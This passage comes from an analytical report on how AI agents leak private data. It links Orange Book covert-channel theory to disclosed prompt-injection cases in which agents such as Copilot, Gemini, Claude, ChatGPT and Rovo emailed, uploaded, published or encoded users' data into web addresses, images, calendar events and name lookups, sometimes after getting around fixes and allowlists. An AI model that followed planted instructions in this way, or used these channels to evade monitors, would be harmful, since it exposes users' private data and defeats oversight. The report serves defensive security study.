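B = 1 / (T_r + T_s + 2T_cs),

where T_s is the average time the sender needs to set the table, T_r is the average time the receiver needs to read it and prepare for the next bit, and T_cs is the time the computer takes to switch from one program to another. On an IBM PS/2, opening a file took 12 milliseconds, closing one took 0.2 milliseconds and a switch took 3 milliseconds.

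There are four cases to average, because the table can be full or not full before each bit, and full or not full after it. In two of them the table is already in the right state and the sender does nothing. One of the others requires an open and the other a close, so T_s is (12 + 0.2)/4 = 3.05 ms. The receiver tries to open a file in every case and has to close it again in half of them, which makes T_r 12 + 0.2/2 = 12.1 ms. The two switches add 6 ms. Each bit therefore takes

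12.1 + 3.05 + 6 = 21.15 ms,

and the channel carries about 47 bits per second.

This formula assumes that zeros and ones are equally common. Millen later devised a more exact method, which takes the limit of log₂N(t)/t as t grows, where N(t) is the number of different messages that can be sent in time t. For the inode table, this method gives 47.63 bits per second, while the simple formula gives 47.28.

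The difference can be larger when one signal takes much longer to send than the other, as with the secret directory described above. For that channel, the guide gives 0.572 bits per second by the simple formula and 0.512 by Millen's method. These figures cannot both be right, because Millen's method finds the maximum rate and should never give the lower figure. Solving the guide's equation gives about 0.74 bits per second, so the printed 0.512 appears to be an arithmetic error. The error would not have changed the channel's assessment, since all three values lie between the Orange Book's two thresholds.

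Other users' activity also affects the rate. Millen illustrates this with a machine that has one switch, which the sender, the receiver and a third user can all flip. The receiver can see the switch's position. If the receiver knows how many times everyone else has flipped it, the position reveals whether the sender flipped it an odd or even number of times, which is one bit per look. Otherwise, the capacity is 1 − H(q) bits per look, where q is the probability that the others flipped the switch an even number of times and H is the entropy function. The channel carries about half a bit per look when q is 0.9 and nothing when q is 0.5.

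Other programs running on a real computer usually interfere with a channel. Gligor's guide cites an analysis in which they reduced the bandwidth of typical channels by up to about 75%, but a sender could wait until they were idle. Evaluators therefore calculated the maximum bandwidth as if only the sender and the receiver were using the machine.

### Thresholds of 1 and 0.1 bits per second

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a short chapter in the Department of Defense's Orange Book, calls any bandwidth above 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, given how much it could cost to slow them further. It also recommends that, wherever possible, systems be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second. The National Computer Security Center interprets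 this to mean that developers need not do anything about channels below that rate.

The center conceded that the two lower figures are "not justified based on any specific policy". They reflect what designers could achieve without slowing their systems too much. They offer little protection to a short secret such as a 256-bit encryption key, which would leak in 4 minutes and 16 seconds at 1 bit per second and in 42 minutes and 40 seconds at 0.1 bits per second. A channel just slow enough to go unrecorded could therefore leak the key in under an hour. Through the inode table, the key would leak in less than six seconds.

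Gligor argues that nobody can choose sensible limits without knowing what the system will process, and compares two systems. One handles up to 10,000 satellite images of farmland, each about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. Leaking a large share of them would take so long that auditors would very likely notice, so Gligor considers even that rate tolerable. The other system generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

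The satellite case depends on the assumption that no single image matters much more than the rest. Gligor partly recognises this, adding that information about the images' origin may be more sensitive and need separate handling. Schroeder de Witt's later argument about strategic senders challenges the same assumption, because such a sender would pick the most damaging item first.

### Removing, slowing and recording channels

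Designers could sometimes eliminate a channel by no longer sharing the resource behind it. For example, they could give each security level its own portion of memory, so that one level could not use up another's. But some portions would sit idle while others were full. Other divisions have almost no drawbacks, such as giving each level separate names for the objects that programs use to exchange messages. Gligor suggests handling the bill in Lampson's example with fixed limits on usage or a separate account for each security level.

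Programs at different security levels can also take turns on hardware that can't be divided between them. On a machine with several processors, the system would run programs at the same time only if they had the same level. If every waiting program had a different level, all but one of the processors would be idle.

When eliminating a channel was impractical, designers added noise or delay. Many systems numbered new processes in sequence, so a program could tell from a gap in the numbers that another program had started one. This channel could carry between 10 and 500 bits per second. Choosing the numbers at random reduces that to almost nothing with negligible overhead. For timing channels, Hu introduced "fuzzy time", which randomises the relation between the clock that programs see and real time. It slowed a VAX computer by only 5 to 6%, much better than Lipner's pessimism about timing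 channels in 1975 would suggest. Fuzzy time makes timing less precise but does not remove the shared hardware that causes the delays.

When a channel depends on exhausting a resource, such as the inode table, designers can delay the error message. Ordinary programs seldom encounter that error, so they lose little speed, while anyone using the channel is delayed repeatedly. Gligor advises making the delays adjustable because covert channels run faster on faster computers. Delays are poorly suited to channels such as process numbers, which rely on operations that programs perform all the time.

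The remaining option was to leave the channel open and record its use, in the hope that fear of discovery would deter people from using it. But the Orange Book only required systems to be able to keep such records. It did not require anyone to keep them. The records were also hard to interpret, because the same operation could alter a variable in one situation and view it in another, and could belong to several channels or to none. Audit records at the time showed which program had called which operation, but not which internal variable the operation had altered or viewed. Even a good record would not normally show what had leaked, because the sender could encrypt it first. For some timing channels, auditing was impractical.

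Later systems made more progress on storage channels than on timing channels. Crowell and colleagues describe HiStar, a research operating system that labels even low-level objects such as threads and memory, which removes the obvious storage channels. Its model does not cover timing channels. SELinux, a widely available set of mandatory controls for Linux, does not address covert channels.

### Why open channels come first

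The 1993 guide's most useful argument for anyone listing agents' channels is that a malicious program doesn't need covert channels under discretionary access control. Under this policy, the owner of a file decides who may read it, and a program that runs for the owner has the owner's rights. A malicious program can then put private data into a message or a shared file by permitted means, and the system cannot determine whether the owner wanted that. Gligor concludes that it is "not meaningful" to ask how such a program might use covert channels.

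Under mandatory access control, the system labels data and programs by sensitivity and blocks forbidden flows, even if the program's user would allow them. A malicious program can't send the data directly, so it needs an indirect route to leak the data. By the same reasoning, the National Computer Security Center leaves out channels that only administrators could exploit, since administrators have easier ways to disclose secrets.

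An office assistant that acts with its user's full permissions is like an operating system with only discretionary access control. If it can email anyone, it can send a salary letter to a stranger in one message. Measuring how much the timing of its web requests reveals would do almost nothing for the user's privacy until there are limits on what the assistant can send openly and to whom.

However, the argument covers only whether information can get out, not whether anyone would notice. If someone reads the assistant's sent mail, or a scanner checks it for passwords, an attacker who wants to avoid discovery has a reason to choose a covert channel even though email is open. In his own discussion of auditing, Gligor assumes that fear of detection influences which channels people use. So the argument is better as a guide to priorities than as a reason to ignore covert channels. They matter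 more with every control on the open channels, including allowlists and human approval.

### What an agent lacks

If a harness does enforce firm rules about where data may go, its developers might want to search for covert channels as the Orange Book required. The unpredictability of language models would not stop them, because evaluators assumed that an untrusted program might try anything and analysed the trusted computing base through which it had to act. For agents, the obstacle is analysing the harness, the tools and the outside services through which the model acts.

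A search of the trusted computing base starts from a fixed set of operations. The Secure Xenix manual listed the system's calls, and the list changed only when IBM released a new version. By contrast, people connect new tools to agents as they need them. Some tools, such as a web browser or a command line, can do so many things that one row in a matrix would be close to useless, and nobody could write out all the rows needed instead. Analysts would also have to revisit the whole analysis each time a tool was added, because they can't use the matrix to clear one operation without considering the others.

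The search also needs a specification of what each operation reads and changes. An agent's tool description, like a reference manual, explains what the tool is for and leaves out most side effects. The Xenix manuals were written for programmers and still missed about half of the operations that mattered for one variable. A short tool description may well miss more, although we cannot estimate how much more from the Xenix test. Many of the relevant variables are also in logs, counters and caches on other companies' computers. The harness's developer cannot inspect the code that runs there, and its owner can change it without notice.

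Agents often lack a clear policy as well. Military systems had clearances and classifications, so evaluators could tell which flows were forbidden. But a request to update the team's travel budget does not specify which colleagues may learn the hotel's price. Without a rule, evaluators cannot decide whether to mark a path that reveals the price as L or P.

The old methods could still work for part of an agent. A sandbox with no network connection and a few well-documented file operations is much like the systems Gligor had in mind, and its developers could reasonably try to list its channels, though they would have to stop at any tool that reaches an outside service. Some of the remedies are easier to apply to agents than the search for channels is. Developers who know about a particular channel can have the harness delay an error message or randomise an identifier, even without a complete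 list, and some monitors for agents already limit channel capacity.

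## Disclosed cases: messages, calendar invites, shared files and code commits

The 1993 guide's advice to deal with open channels first fits the leaks that security researchers have since found in AI agents. In the cases below, the agent or a tool it was using put private data into an email, a calendar entry, an upload or a comment on a code-sharing site, where an outsider could read it, so nobody needed a covert channel. All of these cases are demonstrations by researchers except one, a mail connector that somebody published with a hidden copying function.

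### Email and chat

All of an email's recipients can read it, including blind-copied ones the others cannot see. A customer-service agent has to write to people it does not know, so a list of approved recipients offers little protection. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on such an agent in early 2025. The researchers had built it as a smaller replica of one that the consultancy McKinsey made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building platform. Microsoft had featured the original on its YouTube channel.

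The agent acted on any email that reached its inbox, without an employee having to open or approve anything. The researchers wrote to it and got it to email them the names of its data files, then the full contents of one file, and finally dozens of customer records from a connected Salesforce database, as many as would fit in one email.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, released a fix on 24 April and paid a bounty of $8,000. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggest that it is mainly a filter for messages that look like prompt injection. The filter blocks the researchers' original emails, but Zenity expects that differently worded ones could still get through. Filtering incoming mail also does not restrict whom the agent can write to.

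In December 2025 Tenable, another security company, got a different Copilot Studio agent to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. This shows that an agent on the platform could still be vulnerable to prompt injection after the fix, although changing a price is not a leak.

Zenity advises developers to specify exactly which addresses can trigger an agent. That is practical for an internal assistant, but a help desk that answers only known addresses can't serve new customers. Limiting a help desk agent to the records of the customer it is answering would probably be more useful.

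An attacker who supplies the mail tool doesn't have to deceive the model. Many agents get their tools from programs called MCP servers, named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. In September 2025 the security company Koi found that one of these servers, a package called postmark-mcp, was adding an address controlled by its developer as a blind-copy recipient on every email it sent.

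The package took its name from Postmark, an email service that was not involved. According to Postmark, the impostor published 15 harmless versions before adding code that sent blind copies in version 1.0.16. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also records the blind copies.

Koi estimated the damage at 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, but admitted that its figures were guesses. It assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of these 300 belonged to a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

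The true number may well be lower. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, reports 1,643 downloads in total. Some of those were probably of the harmless versions, and one organisation may account for several. ThaiCERT says the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and added the copying on 17 September. Koi describes the tool as having become part of developers' daily work, but according to ThaiCERT's dates, all 15 harmless versions came out within about two days.

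The Hacker News (2025) reported that the developer then deleted the package from npm, the public registry that distributed it. Koi points out that the deletion did not affect existing installations, which kept copying users' mail. Postmark told users to uninstall the package, check their mail logs and consider replacing any passwords they had emailed.

Anthropic notes that users can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin it to one version, so that it does not change after they approve it. Pinning would have protected people who installed postmark-mcp before 17 September. Anyone who first installed it later would have had to notice the one line of code that did the copying.

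In this case, the agent asked the tool to email a particular person, and the tool then added the other recipient. A monitor that inspected only the agent's tool calls would have found nothing wrong. To catch this kind of leak, a monitor has to inspect the email after the tool has prepared it.

Approval rules based on a message's recipient can also fail, because the message may pass data to someone else. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an office agent, is supposed to ask its user before sending an email or a chat message. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that it did not ask when the recipient was the user, and that opening such a message could load an image that sent data to an outsider.

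### Calendar entries

An AI agent can leak information through a shared calendar by creating or editing an event, because the calendar's settings may let people other than the guests see the details. The security company Miggo found that Google's assistant Gemini could leak information about private meetings this way, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

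Gemini reads the titles, times, guests and descriptions of calendar events to answer questions about the user's schedule. Miggo's attack began with an invitation whose description contained instructions for Gemini. These had no effect until the user asked an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then created a new event, wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into its description, and gave the user a harmless answer.

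SecurityWeek reports without qualification that the attacker could read the new event. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) says this was true in some enterprise configurations. Whether the same event leaks information can therefore vary between companies, so a monitor would need to check the calendar's sharing settings as well as the event's text.

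Google confirmed the finding and had fixed the problem by the time Miggo's report came out in January 2026. The published accounts do not describe the fix, so it is unclear whether Google limited what Gemini can write into events or only what Gemini accepts as an instruction.

Because the planted text resembled a request a user might well make, Miggo recommends systems that also track where data came from. Such a system could summarize the week's meetings when the user asks, but refuse the same request in a stranger's invitation.

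### Uploads to an approved address

Anthropic's chat product can run code in a sandbox, and in 2025 Anthropic began letting that code use the network. By default, the code could contact only a short list of approved domains, which Anthropic described as package managers, services that programmers use to download software. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the first entry on the list was the address of Anthropic's own programming interface, through which any customer can upload files to their account.

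Rehberger showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's data to the attacker's Anthropic account. In the demonstration, Claude uploaded the user's most recent chat, which it could look up because it had access to past conversations. Each uploaded file could be up to 30 megabytes. The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused for some time, until Rehberger changed the document.

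Rehberger reported this on 25 October 2025. Within an hour, Anthropic closed the report as out of scope for its bug-reporting programme, calling it a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that the default network setting was a security vulnerability. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such reports are in scope and blamed the closure on a mistake in its process. Anthropic had already warned of the general danger in its documentation and told users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected.

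The path was still open in January 2026, when Anthropic released Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. Two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same kind of upload from a folder of real estate documents. The stolen file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked the user for approval.

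That demonstration used Haiku, a smaller Claude model. In another test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records in the same way. Anthropic had advised Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it is unfair to expect this of people who do not program.

TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer in which the agent's code runs. In May 2026 Anthropic explained that all network traffic had passed through a proxy, a program that checked each destination against the allowlist. Cowork needs Anthropic's interface to function, so the proxy let the uploads through without checking whose account they were going to.

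A new proxy inside the virtual machine accepts only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued for that session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Anthropic could not make this check on its own servers, where a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

Rehberger had suggested a restriction like this in October. He also warned that other domains on the approved list might allow similar leaks, which a check on Anthropic's tokens does not prevent.

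Users can also ask for an upload without knowing it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee what looked like a routine request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt contained ordinary set-up steps and an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

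A filter for prompt injection has little to detect in such a case, because the instruction comes from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have helped, by blocking the outside address or keeping the credentials out of reach. Keeping the credentials out of reach is safer, since the Cowork case shows that an attacker may be able to use an allowed address.

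### Code, comments and tickets

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be private or public. On a public repository, anyone can open an issue to report a problem, programmers can open a pull request to propose changes, and everyone can read both. An agent that maintains a public project therefore reads text written by strangers and publishes text of its own as part of its normal work.

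Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates a leak through GitHub's official MCP server. The test user had a public repository and several private ones, and the agent could read them all. The researchers planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories and copied information from them into a public pull request. This information included the name of a private project, the user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America.

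The pull request proposed adding this information to the project's readme file, its introductory page. Everyone could see the pull request, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, even though the information did not go straight into the file. Programmers often treat pull requests as safe because a person reviews each change before it takes effect. The review protects the code, but it happens after the data has leaked.

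Claude Desktop, the application in this test, asks the user to approve each tool call unless the user turns these requests off, and Invariant says many users do. Users who leave the requests on may not review them carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of that tool's requests.

Invariant argues that GitHub cannot fix this problem by changing its server, because the server only did what the user's account was allowed to do. It recommends giving agents narrower permissions and limiting them to one repository per session. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that such rules, and the monitoring products that Invariant sells, reduce the risk without removing it. The one-repository rule would also prevent legitimate work that involves several projects.

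That rule would not have stopped the leaks that Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University disclosed in April 2026 under the name "Comment and Control". They studied agents that run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when someone opens an issue or pull request. These jobs often hold credentials, so the secret and the public page can belong to the same repository.

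The researchers got three agents to reveal credentials: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. SecurityWeek reports that the Claude agent could disclose them as a security finding or in the job's log. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, the agents returned the credentials in comments or commits (saved changes to the code), and the attacker needed no server outside GitHub. A network allowlist does not prevent this, because an agent that works on GitHub must be able to write to GitHub.

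All three vendors paid bounties, but none published a security advisory, according to Claw Times, which cites reporting by The Register. If this second-hand account is right, people still running an older version of one of these agents may not know that it is vulnerable.

Tickets in other systems raise the same problem. SecurityWeek describes a demonstration by Zenity in which a malicious ticket in Jira, a task-tracking program, contained instructions for the coding agent Cursor to collect credentials. An agent can also leak information by replying to a ticket, because whoever opened the ticket can normally read the replies.

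### Shared destinations

In most of these cases, the data went to a service that the agent had good reason to use. An allowlist of domains would have let the data through, because many people have accounts on the same service and the domain does not identify which account receives it.

| Case | Permitted service | What determined who could read the data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's code tool and Cowork | Anthropic's programming interface | The account key sent with the upload |
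| GitHub connector | GitHub | Whether the repository was public |
| Gemini | Google Calendar | The calendar's sharing settings |
| postmark-mcp | Postmark's email service | The extra recipient on each email |

Anthropic could fix Cowork fairly neatly because each session has only one legitimate account and Anthropic runs the service and issues the tokens. A similar rule is harder to write for an agent that needs to use several accounts or repositories. Someone restricting access to another company's service must also find out how that service identifies accounts and decides who can read each object. These details vary by service, and a new feature can change them.

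Permissions can also change after the agent has acted. If a company makes a private repository public, strangers can read comments an agent left there months earlier. A check when the agent writes a comment can't prevent that, but the company could search the repository for secrets before publishing it.

### What case reports can establish

Case reports are good evidence that a path existed. Rehberger's first successful upload showed that the allowlist did not keep data inside the user's account, even though Claude refused further attempts until he changed the document. But each report describes one version of a product with particular settings. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have all changed these products since, so an old report does not establish that a path is still open.

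Success rates in such reports are easy to misread. Anthropic's 24 out of 25 came from repeating a single prompt that its researcher had written for the purpose. The rate measures how reliably that prompt worked. It doesn't measure how often attackers try this or how well their typical attempts work.

There is even less evidence of actual use. SecurityWeek reports that researchers found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that engage with the internet, but that count includes any agent strangers might reach, whether or not it leaked information. The postmark-mcp package did copy its users' mail, but nobody has published a count of the victims.

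Victims may also see no sign of a theft, so the absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that none took place. Anthropic observes that when injected text makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic made this worse for some customers by isolating Cowork in a virtual machine, because their security software could not monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

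Some channels leave more visible traces than others. A public pull request stays where investigators can find it, and a mail log can list a blind-copied address, but an upload to another customer's account may be visible only to the attacker and the vendor. Known incidents will therefore tend to come from the more visible channels, whether or not attackers prefer them.

Which cases were published also depends on who looked for them and what happened to their reports. Zenity, Koi, Invariant and PromptArmor all sell security products or services for AI, which gives them a reason to study popular products and choose dramatic examples. Their findings can still be accurate, and the makers of the affected products confirmed several of them, but nobody chose these cases as a representative sample. Rehberger's report might have remained unknown if he had accepted the first reply to it.

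The number of known paths is a poor guide to how many remain undiscovered. If two teams searched the same product independently, the overlap in their findings would give a rough estimate of the total, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from how many animals they catch twice. For example, if each team found ten paths and five were the same, the estimated total would be 10 × 10 / 5 = 20, and the teams would have found 15 of them.

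The published cases don't provide the data for such a calculation, because PromptArmor started from Rehberger's discovery and most of the other teams studied different products. Even with two independent searches, the estimate would probably be too low, since both teams would tend to find the paths that are easy to find and miss the harder ones.

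## Disclosed cases: links, images, search queries and name lookups

An agent can also leak data through the requests it makes. To open a page, show an image, run a search or look up a website's network address, software has to send text to another computer, and that text can include private data. In the cases below, data leaked through such a request, usually after a prompt injection. Vendors have fixed most of these leaks, but researchers bypassed several of the fixes by finding a false assumption in them.

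### What a request gives away

A web address includes a domain name, which identifies the site, and further text that specifies what the site's server should return. Sites use that text for search terms, filters and other choices, so it can hold almost anything. In an innocent example from an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT offers a link to a car search service. The link helps the user find a car, but opening it also reveals to the service that the user lives in London.

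Loading an image also sends an address, but the user doesn't have to click anything. Many chatbots write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that can include an image by giving its address. The chat window requests the image as soon as it displays the answer. Even a model with no tools can therefore cause a request to an outside server just by writing an answer.

A search query goes to the search company, whose logs an attacker normally can't read. Queries pose the greatest risk of a leak when the search company itself shouldn't see the information, or when the agent can also open the results.

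Before software contacts a site, it sends a name lookup to a resolver to get the site's network address. If the resolver does not already have the address, it queries a name server that the domain's owner chooses. The owner may be able to log this query even if a firewall then blocks the connection to the site.

| Request | Text it carries | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a link | The web address | The site's operator, and any service that fetches the page for the user |
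| Loading an image | The image's address | The same parties, without a click |
| Searching | The words of the query | The search company, and any firm that relays queries to it |
| Looking up a name | The domain name | Whoever runs the resolver, and whoever runs the domain's name server |

Encryption hides most of a web address from people watching the network, but the server at the other end still has to read it.

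### Image and link leaks up to 2024

In 2023, Johann Rehberger, who later found the upload path in Claude's code tool, reported that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat could leak data through images. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI had no bug bounty programme at the time and showed little interest in fixing the leak. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat in May 2023 with a content security policy, a list of the sources from which the browser may load a page's content.

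OpenAI added a safety check on addresses in December 2023 but did not explain how the check classified addresses as safe. Rehberger found ways around it and presented some of them at a conference in 2024. He also found that OpenAI had left the check out of its macOS and iOS apps.

Even when images are blocked, data can still leak if the user clicks a link. In February 2024 a researcher found that a phishing email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link as invisible characters. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Microsoft fixed this in July. Amazon dealt with a leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer making URLs clickable. This is more reliable than trying to recognise bad links, but it makes sources harder to open.

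### EchoLeak and trusted image sources

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that leaks data through an image. The security company Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider emailed an employee, and when the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot retrieved the email along with company documents. It followed the instructions in the email and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included confidential details. Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack used the image to get the details out.

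Microsoft had three safeguards against this, and each relied on a false assumption:

- A classifier looked for text that gave orders to an AI, but the email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links from answers, but it recognised only one of the ways to write a link in Markdown.
- A content security policy allowed images only from approved domains, on the assumption that a request to such a domain would stop there. A Microsoft Teams service on one of these domains fetched outside pages to make previews, so it passed the request on.

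The third failure matters most for a list of channels. An administrator could have read the whole list of approved domains and found only reputable names. To see the problem, the administrator would have had to know that a service at one of those domains would contact any other site on request.

Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, before Aim Security published the finding on 11 June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Matsuoka notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

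Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also gave customers options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. This reduces the chance that an injection will leak data through any channel, including unknown ones, but Copilot may then miss relevant information that a client or supplier has emailed.

In July 2025, Noma Labs reported ForcedLeak, a similar leak in Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce. An outsider planted instructions in a public form for sales enquiries. When staff later asked Agentforce about the enquiry, image requests carried customer data to a domain on Salesforce's approved list. Information Security Buzz explains that the domain's registration had expired, so someone Salesforce didn't trust could register it.

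Salesforce tightened its rules by 8 September. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Security's research group, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak.

### Addresses that contain no private data

These fixes aimed to keep private data out of the addresses sent to untrusted sites. But an address that contains no private data can still leak information, because the receiver can learn from which address was chosen.

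CamoLeak, which Legit Security disclosed in October 2025, used this kind of signal to leak private data from GitHub's Copilot Chat. GitHub loads outside images through its own proxy, Camo, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed. The assistant therefore could not leak a secret by writing it into a new address. But an attacker could prepare signed addresses in advance, and the assistant's choice among them revealed the data. GitHub responded by turning off images in Copilot Chat.

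The ShadowLeak attack sent data out without using the chat window. It targeted OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that writes reports from many sources and can be connected to a user's Gmail account. Matsuoka describes how an email with hidden instructions got the agent to look for sensitive messages and then visit a web address containing what it had found. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or company network might not detect it, and restrictions on what a browser may display could not prevent it. The researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

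That fix limited which addresses ChatGPT could open. The security company Radware then got around it with an attack called ZombieAgent. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that the fix still let ChatGPT open a set of nearly identical addresses the attacker had prepared. The choice of address carried the data, as in CamoLeak. OpenAI responded with a stricter rule for links from emails, under which an address can qualify by appearing in a well-known public index.

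### OpenAI's check for public addresses

In January 2026 OpenAI described a general version of this rule. A web crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts visits public pages and records their addresses in an index. Before an agent fetches an address automatically, the software checks whether the index contains that exact address. If it does, the agent can go ahead. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and waits for a decision.

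The reasoning is that if an address was public independently of the conversation, the agent did not create it from the user's data. This also helps with redirects, which get around a simple list of trusted sites. A public address may still redirect the agent to a hostile site, but the agent has not added any private data to the address.

Rehberger believes that ChatGPT also accepts any address the user has typed into the conversation. But it prompts the user to confirm every link to a site that has opted out of OpenAI's catalogue.

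OpenAI promises only to prevent the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". It does not promise that a page is trustworthy, that a site will not try to deceive the user, or that browsing is generally safe. The word "quietly" also limits the promise, because a user can still leak the data by approving a warning without reading it.

The check also cannot stop an agent from signaling through its choice of public addresses. Rehberger described this possibility in 2023, and he says OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges it. If an agent chooses one of *N* public pages on a site the receiver controls, its choice carries at most log₂*N* bits, or ten bits per request with 1,024 pages. An address the agent writes freely can hold whole sentences, so the check greatly reduces the channel's capacity, but ten bits are still enough for a short secret such as a diagnosis.

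Rehberger suggests storing each response for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either measure would make a longer message harder to send, though he notes that some data could still get out. He had not tested whether OpenAI already does either.

A check also protects only the features that use it. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the same mechanism covers pages and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Rehberger, who has worked with large engineering teams, warns that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the check or use it.

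PromptArmor showed that a log viewer can leak data even after an application has blocked a malicious answer. In its test, a developer's application blocked the answer and flagged the conversation for review. When the developer opened the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer displayed the answer's Markdown, including an image whose address contained the user's data. Opening the conversation would therefore have leaked the data.

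### Link previews in messaging apps

Messaging apps often fetch a link as soon as it appears in a conversation, to show a title and picture. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, explains that an agent posting in Slack or Discord could leak data this way without anyone clicking the link. Slack lets developers turn previews off for messages their apps post, but they have to know about the danger, and the setting is separate from the agent's own tools.

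More people now talk to their agents through messaging apps, which makes link previews a more common risk. PromptArmor found that the agent OpenClaw was exposed to this risk by default when people used it through Telegram. An agent that is safe in its own chat window can therefore become unsafe in another app, even if its model, tools and permissions stay the same.

### Search tools that also open pages

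An agent that can search usually needs to open what it finds, and administrators may not realise that searching and opening are separate tools. Atlassian's agent, Rovo, works across the task tracker Jira and the document system Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how a user uploaded a file with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo then added the contents of tickets and documents to an attacker's web address and opened it without asking for approval. A user who reopened the chat later would see only the suggested changes to the tickets.

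The leak worked even when an organisation had switched web search off for everyone. The setting removed the search tool but left the tool for opening search results, and that tool would open any address Rovo composed. An administrator would reasonably have concluded from the setting's name that Rovo could no longer contact outside sites.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian opened a case but had not fixed the leak or replied to follow-ups when PromptArmor published its findings more than two months later. PromptArmor also warned that Rovo displays Markdown images, which provide a second way to leak data.

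The company CodeIntegrity demonstrated a similar weakness in Notion's agents in September 2025. Hidden text in a PDF made an agent send private client data through its web search tool. An outsider could receive the data, even though the tool's name suggested that its queries went to a search company.

Other products have leaked data through more general internet tools. Willison describes a PromptArmor demonstration in which a poisoned web page made Google's coding tool Antigravity collect passwords and code, then visit a malicious site with its browser. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that a web page could make xAI's chatbot Grok leak a user's chat data through an internet-connected tool. Adversa AI reported the problem in June and could still reproduce it on 19 August.

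OpenAI's index of public addresses would be little help with search queries, because useful queries often haven't been published anywhere. The software wouldistead have to determine whether a query reveals something the agent learned in the conversation. That is harder than looking up an exact address, since a good query about a user's illness will usually name the illness.

### Name lookups

Name lookups are easy to overlook because people seldom think of them as communication. In 2025 Rehberger showed that Claude Code could leak data through them (CVE-2025-55284). Anthropic had let the agent run a list of commands without asking the user, and some of these performed lookups, which can reveal the name being looked up to an outsider. Anthropic narrowed the list in a later version.

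The evidence is less clear for SalesBleed, a set of flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce that Zenity Labs disclosed on 24 September 2026. As in ForcedLeak, the attack began with a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the enquiry, the agent could send out company names, deal sizes and other customer data. Poireault (2026) writes in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the data was sent out using a technique based on name lookups.

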